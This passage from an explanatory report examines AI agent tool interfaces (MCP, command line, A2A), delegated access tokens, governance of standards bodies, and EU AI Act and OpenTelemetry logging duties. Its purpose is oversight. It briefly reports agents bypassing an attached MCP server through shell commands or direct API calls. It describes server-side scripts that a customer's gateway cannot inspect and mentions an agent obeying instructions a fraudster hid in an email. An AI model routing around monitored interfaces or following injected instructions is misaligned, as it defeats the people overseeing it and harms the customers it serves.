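An agent can also operate a graphical interface through a tool protocol. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai et al., 2026) lists screen capture and simulated mouse and keyboard input among the actions that MCP servers offer. A gateway could therefore log a valid MCP call that contains only a mouse click.

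### Anthropic's account of where each route fits

Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* (April 2026) compares the first three routes. Direct API calls work well for one agent and one service. With ten agents and twenty services, developers might have to build 200 connections, each with its own login handling. Command-line programs are quick to set up wherever the agent has a shell and a file system, but many web and phone agents have neither. These programs also usually keep credentials in a file on disk. MCP takes more work at first, but one remote server can then serve any compatible application. Anthropic expects mature services to offer all three.

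Anthropic created MCP and sells a hosted agent service that the article recommends, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But Haldar, in *Skills, CLIs, and MCP*, divides the work similarly. He prefers command-line programs for a personal agent on a machine whose owner has already logged in to everything. In a company, he prefers MCP because one team can run the official servers for everyone else's agents.

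### When the agent writes code to call tools

Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and companies usually pay by the token. Most MCP clients send the model every tool's description in advance and pass every result through it. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, from November 2025, gives the example of an agent that copies a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a sales database. The model reads the transcript, then writes it out again in the next tool call, which could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting.

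Anthropic proposed presenting the tools as code files instead. The model opens only the files it needs and writes a short program that moves the transcript without the model reading it. Anthropic reported that this cut token use by 98.7%, from 150,000 to 2,000, in a single worked example. Its April article reported that processing results in code cut token use by about 37% on complex tasks. Red Hat's *Code execution with MCP* (2026) reports a 53% reduction for the company's own similar tool. But calling tools through code may fail more often. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) tested agents on office tasks and found that this method had the lowest success rate per call on both benchmarks.

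The effect on oversight depends on where the program runs. In Anthropic's 2025 design, it runs in a sandbox on the agent's side, and each tool call still goes through the MCP client. A gateway can therefore receive every refund separately, with the real amount. The client can also replace customers' email addresses with placeholders before the model reads them, restore them in the next call, and enforce rules about which tools may receive which data. However, a reviewer who relies on the conversation sees less, because the intermediate results never appear there.

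The other design sends the program to the server. Anthropic recommends this for services with hundreds of operations and gives the example of Cloudflare, an internet company whose MCP server covers about 2,500 API endpoints with two tools, `search` and `execute`. A gateway receives the tool name `execute` and a script. To enforce "never delete a customer's website", it would have to predict what the script will do, the same problem the harness had with `bash release.sh`. Cloudflare can still check each operation as the script runs, but the customer's own gateway can't. MCP could therefore become the most widely used route and still become less useful as an enforcement point.

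### The case for the command line

On 28 February 2026, Eric Holmes published an essay declaring MCP dead, which quickly reached the top of the programmers' forum Hacker News, according to MCP Playground. Conffab's *MCP is dead. Long live the CLI* (2026) quotes his argument that models already know command-line programs from millions of manual pages, forum answers and shell scripts. Peter Steinberger, who created the personal agent OpenClaw, made a similar case that month. Nordic APIs' *MCP vs. CLI* (2026) reports his view that the best tool for agents is the command line, which has been on people's desktops for 50 years. If the model doesn't know a program, the agent can run it with `--help` and read the instructions.

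However, a company's internal program won't be in the training data. chrlschn.dev's *MCP is Dead; Long Live MCP!* (2026) argues that agents have to read about such a program at length, just as they read MCP tool descriptions. It adds that MCP's critics tend to treat local and remote servers as the same thing, although organisations use them for different purposes.

In *Code execution with MCP*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he no longer used MCP with coding agents at all. By July 2026, he was returning to it, as he wrote in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)* (Willison, 2026), partly because the new version is simpler to build for. His other reason was oversight, since an agent with a shell and internet access can do almost anything, while a short list of MCP tools is "easier to audit and control".

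Experiments haven't settled whether agents work better with predefined tools or with commands. On one office benchmark in *Is Bash All You Need?*, agents with a shell used a median of 9,000 tokens per task on tool calls, compared with 19,600 for agents that had only predefined tools, and their calls succeeded about equally often. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) gave models the same actions either through MCP or as commands. One model scored 20.1 with MCP and 56.7 with commands on simulated household tasks, but 64.4 with MCP and 59.5 with commands in a simulated online shop.

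*The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero et al., 2026) tested seven harnesses on one GitHub task. In harnesses that support both MCP and the command line, the task took 0.43 to 29 times as many tokens through MCP as through the command line. The choice of harness affected cost more, and more consistently, than the choice between MCP and the command line.

### What agents use in practice

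The best usage data come from programming. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost two million tool calls from real coding sessions between January and September. More than 45% were shell commands, and 1.4% went to MCP servers that users had installed. The developers had all agreed to publish their sessions, and about 69% of the data came from Claude Code, so other users may differ. *AgentLogs* (2026) covers 28.5 million calls by cloud coding agents on GitHub, nearly all of them by Copilot, and 37.4% of those calls were shell commands.

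A shell command may itself be a web request, such as a direct API call. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) examined the commands that agents ran on GAIA, a benchmark of general research questions. With several of the models tested, about a quarter of these commands were `curl`, which sends web requests.

Counting calls probably understates MCP's importance, since an agent may read fifty files before it updates one customer's ticket. Atlassian, which makes project management software, says nearly a third of calls to its MCP tools write data. Neither coding dataset covers agents in customer support or finance, where fewer services may have a good command-line program. Data from those agents would be the most useful evidence on whether MCP is becoming a chokepoint.

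Agents given an MCP server may bypass it. In an early experiment, Alier Forment and colleagues attached GitHub's MCP server in 21 runs but left other ways to access GitHub available. Only six runs used the MCP tools exclusively, while six others finished the task with shell commands alone, and some agents queried GitHub's web API directly. Naming the intended interface in the prompt made little difference.

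The team then removed the credentials for the other routes. After that, all 25 command-line runs with recorded tool calls used only the command line. Of the 17 MCP runs, 11 used only MCP tools and two still called none. An agent could still try another route, but GitHub would refuse it access to the private repository without a credential.

### A check that survives a change of route

A service has to accept or reject each request, whatever software sent it. If an agent lacks permission to issue refunds, switching from MCP to the command line won't let it issue them.

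Suppose Ben, who works in the shop's support team, lets an agent issue refunds for him. The shop's login service gives the agent a delegated access token of the kind that OAuth uses. In plain words, the token contains:

```
issuer     login.shop.example
user       ben
client     support-agent
audience   api.pay.example
scope      refunds:create
expires    15:00 today
```

The payment service can verify that a trusted issuer created the token and that the token is meant for this service, covers refunds and hasn't expired. It can also apply its own $500 limit. These checks work the same way whether the request came from a command-line program or a script.

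The token doesn't record why the agent is requesting the refund or what it did beforehand. Ben may have asked for the refund because a parcel arrived late, or the agent may have obeyed an instruction that a fraudster hid in an email. The issuer could add a "purpose" field, but it would fill in that field before the agent acted, and the agent could still use the token for something else until 15:00. A narrower scope and an earlier expiry limit the damage, but the token still wouldn't show why the agent used it.

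Normally, any program that obtains a login token can use it, so it matters where the token is stored. If a command-line program keeps its token in an ordinary file, other programs that the agent runs may be able to read it. Anthropic's hosted service keeps login tokens in a vault and adds them to MCP connections itself. In a comment that Willison (2026) quoted in June, Sean Lynch called this separation MCP's real advantage over the command line and suggested that the ideal MCP might be "just an auth gateway for the API and nothing else". A gateway that must add the token to every request can also inspect requests and refuse them.

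Screen control gives the service the least information about the agent. If the agent works in a browser where Ben has logged in, the payment service receives Ben's ordinary session, with nothing like the `client` field above. The service will therefore record Ben as the person who issued the refund.

### Servers that confuse their callers

An MCP server often holds the credential for the service behind it, so a valid credential identifies the server that sent a request but not the agent that asked for it. If the server stores one person's login and accepts calls from any program that can reach it, all of those programs can act with that person's permissions.

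Huang and colleagues call this "caller identity confusion". They analysed the code of 6,137 MCP servers, ran some of them to confirm the results, and found insecure authorisation in 2,846 (46.4%). These servers either had no check or reused an earlier approval without establishing who was calling. The team also found authentication flaws in eight of 87 widely used MCP-related projects that could let an attacker run commands on the server, and reported the flaws to the developers.

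The 46.4% doesn't measure how many servers a stranger could break into. A server on one person's laptop may safely store a login as long as only one agent can call it. The server becomes dangerous once a second program can reach it, and the service behind it can't detect the change.

### When agents delegate to other agents

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for handing a task from one agent to another. Google announced it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. An agent publishes an "Agent Card" that lists its skills and the login methods it accepts (Rijo, 2026, *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*). According to the Agentic AI Foundation, since version 1.0, from March 2026, developers can sign these cards so that others can verify an agent's identity.

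The calling agent sends its access token in an HTTP header, separate from the message, as a sample request in Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* shows. If the remote agent needs further permission during a task, it sets the task's state to `AUTH_REQUIRED` and waits. CBINEWS's *只有MCP和A2A，撑不起10万级AI智能体群* (2026), a Chinese trade article, notes that the calling side has to obtain the credential for that permission outside the protocol. It also quotes the security executive Kevin Paige, who compares MCP and A2A to dial tones that don't determine who may make the call.

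A2A has no standard field for the person behind a request. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, Rachel Neriya Schifter describes the problem this caused at the data company Eon, where teams can define "active customer" differently, so the right answer depends on who is asking. Eon put the user's identity into the conversation identifier, and the remote agent now reads the company's data catalogue with that user's access token. This works because Eon runs both agents. Schifter would like the specification to include a proper field for the user's identity.

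The remote agent also returns only the output it selects, without its reasoning or tool calls. If the agent belongs to another company, the shop's gateway can't detect whether the agent read a customer record before sending an email.

More than 150 organisations back A2A, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft support it in their cloud services, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). But organisations can back a protocol without using it. Rijo reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A, though 22 firms are too few to represent the industry.

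Payments need a more specific record of consent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which daily.dev's *A year of open collaboration celebrating the anniversary of A2A* lists as related to A2A, uses signed statements called mandates. In the design Google published in September 2025, a buyer who is present signs the exact basket and price, while one who will be away signs limits in advance, such as a maximum price. A mandate can therefore tie approval to one purchase, whereas a scope such as `refunds:create` covers any number of refunds until the token expires. But the mandate doesn't record what the agent read before it chose the product. Google named more than 60 supporting organisations at launch, but that figure doesn't measure how many purchases people now make through AP2.

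## Who controls an interface once others depend on it?

Suppose the shop wants every refund request to name the supervisor who approved it. MCP has no field for this, and the shop can't add one on its own or easily switch to another protocol.

### Why a worse interface can survive

The economist Paul David made this kind of problem famous in 1985 with the example of the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. David argued that this cycle, which economists call lock-in, kept QWERTY in place even though August Dvorak's rival layout was faster.

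In 1989 Brian Arthur published a model of how lock-in begins. People take turns, in random order, choosing between two technologies. Some prefer the first and some the second, but each becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. If chance gives one a large enough lead, even people who would have preferred the other start choosing it.

A small example shows why nobody leaves afterwards. A hundred companies use an old interface with a quality of 20, and a new interface has a quality of 50. Each company's benefit is the quality of its interface plus one point for every other company using the same one.

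| What happens | Benefit to a company that stays | Benefit to a company that moves |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 20 + 99 = 119 | – |
| One company moves alone | 20 + 98 = 118 | 50 + 0 = 50 |
| Everyone moves | – | 50 + 99 = 149 |

Each company would gain 30 points if they all moved together, but the first to move alone would lose 69. Once 35 have moved, the next company would get 85 points by following them and 84 by staying.

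Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in 1985 that whether an industry switches to a new standard depends on what companies know about each other. If every company knows that all the others want the new standard, the first can switch and expect the rest to follow. If they are unsure, each may wait, and the industry can keep a standard that every company would rather drop.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the keyboard story in 1990. They argued that the US Navy study behind the Dvorak keyboard's reputation was badly designed and that Dvorak himself may have been involved in it, while a later government test found no advantage in retraining typists. They also argued that when a switch offers a large gain, somebody can profit from organising it. In the example, if the new interface had a quality of 120, the first company could switch alone and still be one point better off. An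 adapter that let it keep reaching the other 99 would also help.

The critics' reply is weaker for oversight features, because often one company has to implement the feature and another benefits. For example, the supervisor's name would help the shop and its auditor, but the payment company would have to change its server.

Central maintainers can solve the waiting problem by announcing a new version and a date. The Kubernetes maintainers did this when they removed PodSecurityPolicy. The July 2026 version of MCP broke compatibility with the previous one, but the Agentic AI Foundation says cloud platforms and tool makers adapted within days. Users who can't easily leave therefore depend heavily on whoever decides what goes into the next version.

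### Votes, fees and licences

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes and Open Policy Agent, mostly separates funding from technical decisions. The CNCF (2015) charter, as amended in December 2023, lets each top-tier member appoint a director to the board and gives the two lower tiers up to six seats between them. The board controls the budget and trademarks and makes no technical decisions beyond helping to set the foundation's overall scope. But it elects six of the eleven people on the technical committee that accepts new projects. Users elect two, project maintainers elect one, and the committee chooses the last two. A project that joins keeps its own technical governance, so a paying member gets no vote on what an admission webhook receives.

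At AUTOSAR, the core partners make both kinds of decision. They manage the partnership and decide unanimously, according to its FAQ. AUTOSAR (2026) lists ten core partners: the carmakers BMW, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz, Toyota and Volkswagen, and the suppliers Aumovio, Bosch, DENSO, Huawei and Vector. Other companies can pay for influence below that level. According to AUTOSAR's *We offer a worldwide network of 350+ partners*, a company in the most expensive tier pays €90,000 a year and contributes the work of six full-time employees, one of whom joins the team that leads the projects. A company that only wants to use the standard pays €21,000.

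A large manufacturer pays the OPC Foundation more than a small one, because fees depend on sales, but both get one vote. The OPC Foundation's *Articles of Association* (2026) also give a vote to companies that only use OPC products, and limit each company to one employee on the board.

The Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts MCP, guarantees each top-tier member a board seat. According to its *Members* page, this tier costs $350,000 or more and is limited to eight companies, and all eight places are taken. The next tier costs at least $200,000 and gives members a say in who fills a shared board seat.

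| | CNCF | AUTOSAR | OPC Foundation | Agentic AI Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may propose a change | depends on the project | partners, in working groups | members, in working groups | for MCP, anyone |
| Who decides | each project's maintainers | core partners, by unanimity | the elected board and the technical bodies under it | each project's maintainers |
| What money buys | board seats, and through them influence over the technical committee | the right to use the standard, and places in its working groups | a vote, test tools and access to the test laboratory | board seats, and a say in which projects join |
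| Who tests conformance | the board may set up a certification test | AUTOSAR published acceptance tests in 2014 and 2015 | the foundation's laboratory and test tools | for MCP, a shared test suite |
| May a dissenter copy the work and leave? | yes, but without the name | no | only by writing a new specification | for MCP, yes |

Of the four, the OPC Foundation has the clearest penalty for false claims about testing. Its board can expel a member that misrepresents a product's certification, if three-quarters of the directors present agree.

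CNCF's code and MCP's specification are under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone may copy, change and republish them. For example, a group of companies could publish a version of MCP with an approval field. But a group that copied a CNCF project would need a new name for it, because the Linux Foundation, CNCF's parent organisation, owns the trademarks.

AUTOSAR's copyright notice, as reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB, allows people to copy the specifications only unchanged and for information, and requires a licence for commercial use. The OPC Foundation's rules fall in between. According to its *OPCF IPR FAQs* (2018), members must license any patents needed to implement the standard free of charge to anyone who implements it, including non-members. But its *OPC Specifications Agreement of Use* forbids copying and redistributing the text. Someone who disagrees with the standard can therefore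 build OPC UA products but can't publish an amended edition of it.

Companies can be locked in to an interface even when they have the right to copy it. In the example with 100 companies, if ten left together, each would have 59 points and would do better to return. But if fifty left, each would have 99, and the others would gain by following them. The threat to leave under an open licence is therefore much stronger when it comes from a group of large cloud companies than from one shop.

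### How MCP moved to a foundation

On 9 December 2025 the Linux Foundation announced the Agentic AI Foundation and its first three projects. Anthropic donated MCP, and OpenAI donated AGENTS.md, the format for project instructions. Block, a payments company, donated goose, an open-source agent. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) listed eight top-tier members: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. By October 2026 it also hosted A2A and two gateways for agent traffic, agentgateway and Agent Router.

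InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* quotes a programmer who thought donating MCP to a foundation was premature, because the protocol was barely a year old and still unsettled, whereas Google had already proved Kubernetes in practice. The article also quotes Simon Willison, who wanted a community-managed specification, with a compliance test, for the format in which programs send requests to OpenAI's models. Dozens of slightly incompatible imitations of that format existed, which shows that a format can spread widely without a shared body in charge of it.

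The foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects. When it announced the donation, Model Context Protocol (2025) said that each project would keep "full autonomy" over its technical direction and that the same people would keep making decisions about MCP. The board therefore can't order MCP's maintainers to add an approval field. The foundation also has a technical committee with one person from each top-tier member, but according to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026), its job is to review new projects and set the requirements for them.

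Two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, have final authority over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and both work at Anthropic. Under MCP's published governance rules, they can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers, who vote on proposals. Only lead maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules, and each change needs approval from two-thirds of the core maintainers and from LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that is MCP's legal home. If both lead maintainers left, the core maintainers would choose their successors.

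The donation thus gave MCP a neutral legal home, but employees of Anthropic, which created it, still have the final say on its design. Even so, Anthropic can't simply dictate the protocol. The six other core maintainers include Nick Cooper of OpenAI, who also sits on the foundation's board, and Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services, whom Model Context Protocol (2026) welcomed in April. The rules assign these roles to individuals, so a maintainer who changes jobs keeps the role, and the old employer has no right to a replacement. Lead maintainers must also explain their reasoning in public.

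### Getting a new field into MCP

The shop doesn't have to join the foundation to ask for its approval field. Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced Specification Enhancement Proposals in July 2025 as the main way for anyone to suggest a change. The shop's proposal would go through these steps:

1. The shop writes the proposal, submits it publicly and finds a maintainer to sponsor it.
2. Maintainers and other contributors discuss it, and the core maintainers vote at one of their fortnightly meetings. A lead maintainer can veto the result.
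3. Somebody builds a working version, because the project requires an implementation before it finalises a proposal.
4. Somebody adds a matching scenario to MCP's conformance suite, a shared set of tests.

The last step is new in the July 2026 release and applies to proposals that change the standard itself. The maintainers also use the suite to score the official software kits that many developers use to build clients and servers. If the kits must send an approval field to pass, the field could spread quickly. But a test can only check that a client sends a supervisor's name in the right place, not that the supervisor looked at the refund.

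Extensions offer an easier route. An extension has its own repository and maintainers, and a client and server use it only if both support it. The shop and the payment company could start with an extension and try to make it official later. But other payment companies could ignore it, leaving the shop with a field that works with only one supplier.

Removing a feature now takes longer than it used to. The maintainers must wait at least twelve months after deprecating a feature before they can remove it, and the removal needs a separate proposal.

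The rule did not protect session identifiers, because the maintainers removed them in the same release that introduced it. They had published their plan the previous December and frozen the text ten weeks before the release, as Model Context Protocol explained in May. A company whose gateway grouped calls by session had some warning but no vote on the change. The maintainers say they don't intend such breaking changes to be normal.

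### When the maintainers change employer

In August 2025 the creators of Open Policy Agent (OPA) and many of their colleagues at Styra joined Apple. Apple already used OPA heavily to help control access to its cloud services. Apple also had a representative on CNCF's board by September 2024, according to CNCF's *Minutes of a meeting of the Governing Board* (2025).

The Open Policy Agent (OPA) team announced that the project would stay in CNCF with the same licence, governance and maintainers, although some maintainers now had a different employer. The team also began moving several Styra products into the project, including a commercial edition of OPA with features previously limited to paying customers.

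Apple can't take back OPA's code, which anyone may already copy, or claim its name, which belongs to the Linux Foundation. But it can decide how OPA's creators, who now work for Apple, spend their working hours. If Apple gave them other work, CNCF could look for new maintainers but couldn't make the creators stay.

The announcement describes intentions, such as monthly releases and general improvements like better type checking and decision logs, so it doesn't show which kind of control matters more. Better evidence would be how the maintainers treat features that other users need and Apple doesn't. The foundation's rules are working if the maintainers review and release those features as readily as before, but if such requests wait for years while Apple's go through, Apple is in control as the maintainers' employer, even though no rule has changed.

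### AI companies and the interface that oversees them

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all sell agents and help run the foundation that hosts MCP and A2A. They have reasons to leave out some oversight features. Mandatory approvals would make agents slower to use, and a required identifier linking all of an agent's actions would make it easier to prove what went wrong. The maintainers said they removed sessions to make large services easier to run. Nothing in their account suggests that they wanted to avoid scrutiny, but the change still removed something an investigator might have used.

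There is also a good case for letting implementers write the interface. Delimarsky, who worked on developer tools at Microsoft before he joined Anthropic, co-wrote MCP's authorisation rules. He brought in an existing internet standard that lets a client name the server it wants a token for, which supports MCP's requirement that a server accept only tokens issued for it. A regulator could have required "secure tokens" without knowing that this mechanism existed or how developers would use it.

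Implementers also want different things. Bloomberg is a top-tier member of the Agentic AI Foundation, and American Express and JPMorgan Chase joined the second tier in February 2026. Such companies run agents in a regulated industry and may need records that an AI company would find a nuisance to provide. Similarly, AUTOSAR's carmakers help decide what the standard contains and also have to satisfy the authorities that approve their cars. Implementers' knowledge is a strong reason to have them draft an interface, but it does little to justify letting them alone decide what it must record.

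None of the four bodies reserves a vote for a regulator, a civil-society group or a safety researcher. Universities and government agencies can join OPC working groups and read drafts but cannot vote. AUTOSAR lets universities and non-profits take part for free under individual agreements. Approved non-profit, academic and government bodies also join the Agentic AI Foundation for free, but have no vote and no board seat. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) reports that 12 such members joined in one quarter, and mentions national laboratories, government agencies and universities. It presents them as adopters of the standards rather than as supervisors of the companies that write them.

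The Agentic AI Foundation has a working group on "governance, risk and regulatory alignment", and others on security and on tracing what agents do. Members of every tier may take part, but members of the top two tiers chair the groups. The groups send their proposals to the foundation's board and technical committee, neither of which decides what MCP contains. A safety researcher who wanted the approval field would do better to submit a proposal directly to MCP, which requires no membership or fee. The proposal would still need a maintainer to sponsor it and a majority of the core maintainers to support it.

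## How do laws, standards and buyers turn an interface into an obligation?

MCP's maintainers may never add the approval field the shop wants. People outside the project could still give the payment company a reason to record who approved each refund, in one of three ways:

- A law can require a result and let companies choose how to achieve it, often through an interface they already share. UN Regulation 155 does this for attacks on cars.
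- Official guidance or a technical standard can name the interface to use.
- A buyer can require the interface in a contract.

### How US agencies named admission control

The *Kubernetes Hardening Guide* (2022) is an example of guidance that names an interface. The US National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it for people who run national security systems and critical infrastructure. They first advise administrators to use "a technical control" that prevents privileged containers. They then explain that an admission controller "can intercept and process requests to the Kubernetes API prior to persistence" and say that "Production Kubernetes administrators should adopt Pod Security Admission".

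This advice gives an auditor something definite to check. Pod Security Admission restricts nothing until somebody chooses a level, so the auditor should ask which level the organization enforces in each namespace rather than whether the feature is on.

The agencies also suggest using an admission webhook to scan container images and block unsafe ones. Kubernetes (2021) warned that a scan can take an unpredictable amount of time, so new pods might start too slowly when an application is busiest. Administrators who followed the advice without testing it could have made their services less reliable.

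The guide also went out of date quickly. The August 2022 edition describes Pod Security Admission as a beta feature and includes an appendix on PodSecurityPolicy for administrators still using it. Kubernetes 1.25, released the same month, made Pod Security Admission stable and removed PodSecurityPolicy.

### Which agents the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act mostly requires results. Its duties on record-keeping and human oversight apply to "high-risk" AI systems, a category that depends on how a system is used, not on whether it is an agent. The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that filters job applications generally is, because Annex III lists recruitment as a high-risk use.

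These duties were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them:

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or safety components of products, under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system on the market before its compliance date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

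The amendment left Articles 12 and 14 unchanged. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system's operation and the system after its sale. aai-institute notes in its engineering guidance that the Act doesn't specify what data to record. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, for which Article 12 lists four minimum items.

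Article 19 requires providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, to keep the logs for at least six months. According to the text published by activemind.legal, the requirement covers only logs "under their control". An agent's provider may control the harness's log but not the log of another company's MCP server.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to enable the people who supervise the system, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system in a safe state. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation using it, or do both.

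### Three duties and the interfaces that could meet them

Suppose a recruiter, Carla, supervises an agent that reads 200 applications, checks references through another company's MCP server, and emails the candidates it rejects.

| Duty | Interface that could help | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Record events | hooks in the harness, a gateway's log, trace identifiers | actions inside scripts, records held by other companies, a standard field for approval |
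| Interrupt the system | the harness, which can stop the loop | a common way to stop work already under way elsewhere, or to undo it |
| Understand the output | the conversation and permission prompts in the harness | results that never enter the conversation, and a reliable account of why the model chose an action |

Recording is the easiest of the three. The harness can log every tool call it makes, the MCP server can log the reference checks, and a shared trace identifier can connect the two logs. But the logs may not cover what happens inside a script.

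A complete log of tool calls may still not be enough. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from the way people and AI systems work together, such as unclear roles or supervision that nobody carries out. In Carla's case, the log might show that she clicked "approve" 200 times but not whether she opened a single application. The paper calls logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls "conformance-insufficient" for such work. That is a strong reading of Article 12, which requires logging of events "relevant for" monitoring and doesn't mention the quality of supervision. Still, Article 14 requires supervision to be effective, and a provider would struggle to show that without some record of what the supervisors did.

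A stop button alone may not bring an agent's work to a "safe state". Suppose Carla presses it after the agent has sent 80 rejections. The harness can refuse the next tool call, but it can't recall those emails. If a script on another server is sending them, the script may continue after the harness has stopped. Someone would then have to cancel its access token or get the email service to refuse its requests. A safe state here might mean putting the other 120 candidates on hold and giving Carla a list of the 80 who were sent rejections so she can write to them. The provider has to design this for the particular job, because a general instruction to stop doesn't define what is safe.

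To understand a rejection, Carla needs the facts the agent used and the criteria it applied. The harness can show her the conversation, but if the agent compared the candidates in code, the conversation may not include the intermediate results. She can ask the model for its reasons, but its answer may not describe what led to the decision. No change to a message format would solve that problem. A provider could help more by making the agent apply written criteria and link each one to a passage in the application that Carla could check.

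### European standards are still drafts

The Act relies on "harmonised standards", written at the European Commission's request, to fill in the details. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system following that standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Providers may comply in other ways, but must then show that their approach is adequate. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists logging and human oversight among the subjects the Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to cover.

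Neither the logging standard nor the human oversight standard is ready. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft on logging, went out for comment on 28 May 2026 and is planned for publication on 30 May 2027. That would leave providers about six months before the first duties apply. DIN, the German standards body, accepted comments until 7 October on its edition of the human oversight draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). A quality management standard is further along; CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records that voting on it closed on 11 June, but lists it as not yet harmonised.

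The European logging draft builds on an international draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) explains that the international text supplies the technical foundation and the European text connects it to the Act. The international text had reached its final draft by June 2026.

Neither the European draft nor the international draft makes MCP, OAuth or a trace format compulsory through a binding reference. The European draft has binding references to three other AI standards, and the international draft has none. The international draft includes an example data structure for logs, but only in a non-binding annex. The oversight draft's clause headings cover functions such as "override", "reverse" and "safe state transition" but don't mention a protocol or harness hooks.

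The logging draft requires records that let an authority or the provider reconstruct enough of the system's operation to verify that it stayed within its intended purpose. If a possible harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until people can identify the harm and trace its cause. An "event" can be something expected that didn't happen, so a provider could log a missing approval, although the draft's general examples are mostly changes in sensor readings, performance and data quality.

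CEN and CENELEC are trying to speed up the work, which may make early gaps harder to fix. They decided that, as a temporary measure, they could skip the final vote on a standard if the consultation on it went well (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). Comments from the consultation would then wait for the next version. If they do this with the logging standard, a company that asked in 2026 for a field for approvals might not get one until after the first edition.

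### What NIST has named

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has come closer to naming agent interfaces. In February 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards and open protocols. The same month, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents and control their access. The paper listed MCP and OAuth, but not harness hooks, among the specifications that a demonstration project might use.

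That list doesn't oblige anyone to use MCP. A demonstration project can show companies how to combine existing specifications, and may reveal where they don't fit together. But if NIST later publishes detailed instructions, buyers can cite them in contracts, and companies may then treat the choice of protocol as settled.

### A common log format

An auditor who inspects ten companies' agents will find ten sets of logs. OpenTelemetry, the monitoring standard that MCP's maintainers recommend, could make these logs comparable. It records each operation as a "span" with a start time, an end time and a set of named fields. A trace links the spans that belong to one task. For Carla's agent, part of a trace might look like this:

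```
invoke_agent   recruiting-agent      10:02:11 – 10:02:49
  chat         (call to the model)   10:02:11 – 10:02:15
  execute_tool check_reference       10:02:16 – 10:02:21
  chat         (call to the model)   10:02:21 – 10:02:26
  execute_tool send_rejection        10:02:27 – 10:02:28
```

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give the fields common names. These were the main ones for agents in early 2026:

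| Information | Field | When software records it |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of operation | `gen_ai.operation.name` | always |
| Agent | `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.id` | if available |
| Conversation | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | if available |
| Model | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` | normally |
| Amount of text processed | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | normally |
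| Tool and call | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | normally |
| Tool's arguments and result | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | only if somebody switches this on |
| Instructions and messages | `gen_ai.system_instructions`, `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | only if somebody switches this on |
| Type of error | `error.type` | if the operation fails |

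At that time the conventions still had "development" status, so names could change. The project had already replaced `gen_ai.system`, the field for the company providing the model, with `gen_ai.provider.name`. An auditor who searched old and new logs for only one of these names would miss records.

With these fields, the auditor could ask every company how often its agent called `send_rejection` and how many calls failed. To find out which candidates the agent rejected, the auditor would need the arguments, and a company that had left argument logging off couldn't recover them from these logs. Companies have a good reason to leave it off, because the arguments may contain names, addresses and other personal data. A provider of a high-risk system would have to decide which arguments it needs to record and how to protect them.

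The conventions had no standard field for an action's purpose or for the person who approved it. A company can add its own, such as `approved_by`, but another might call the same field `reviewer` or record only that somebody clicked a button. The auditor could still ask for this information but would have to work out what each company's field meant before comparing the answers.

### What a buyer can put in a contract

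A contract can fill some of these gaps without waiting for a standard. For example, Carla's employer could require the following from the company that checks references:

> For every tool call, the supplier shall record the trace identifier it receives, the time and the result, and shall keep these records for twelve months.

Both sides can test this before signing. Carla's employer sends a call with a known identifier and asks the supplier to find the record. The clause also makes something that is optional in MCP mandatory, but only for this supplier.

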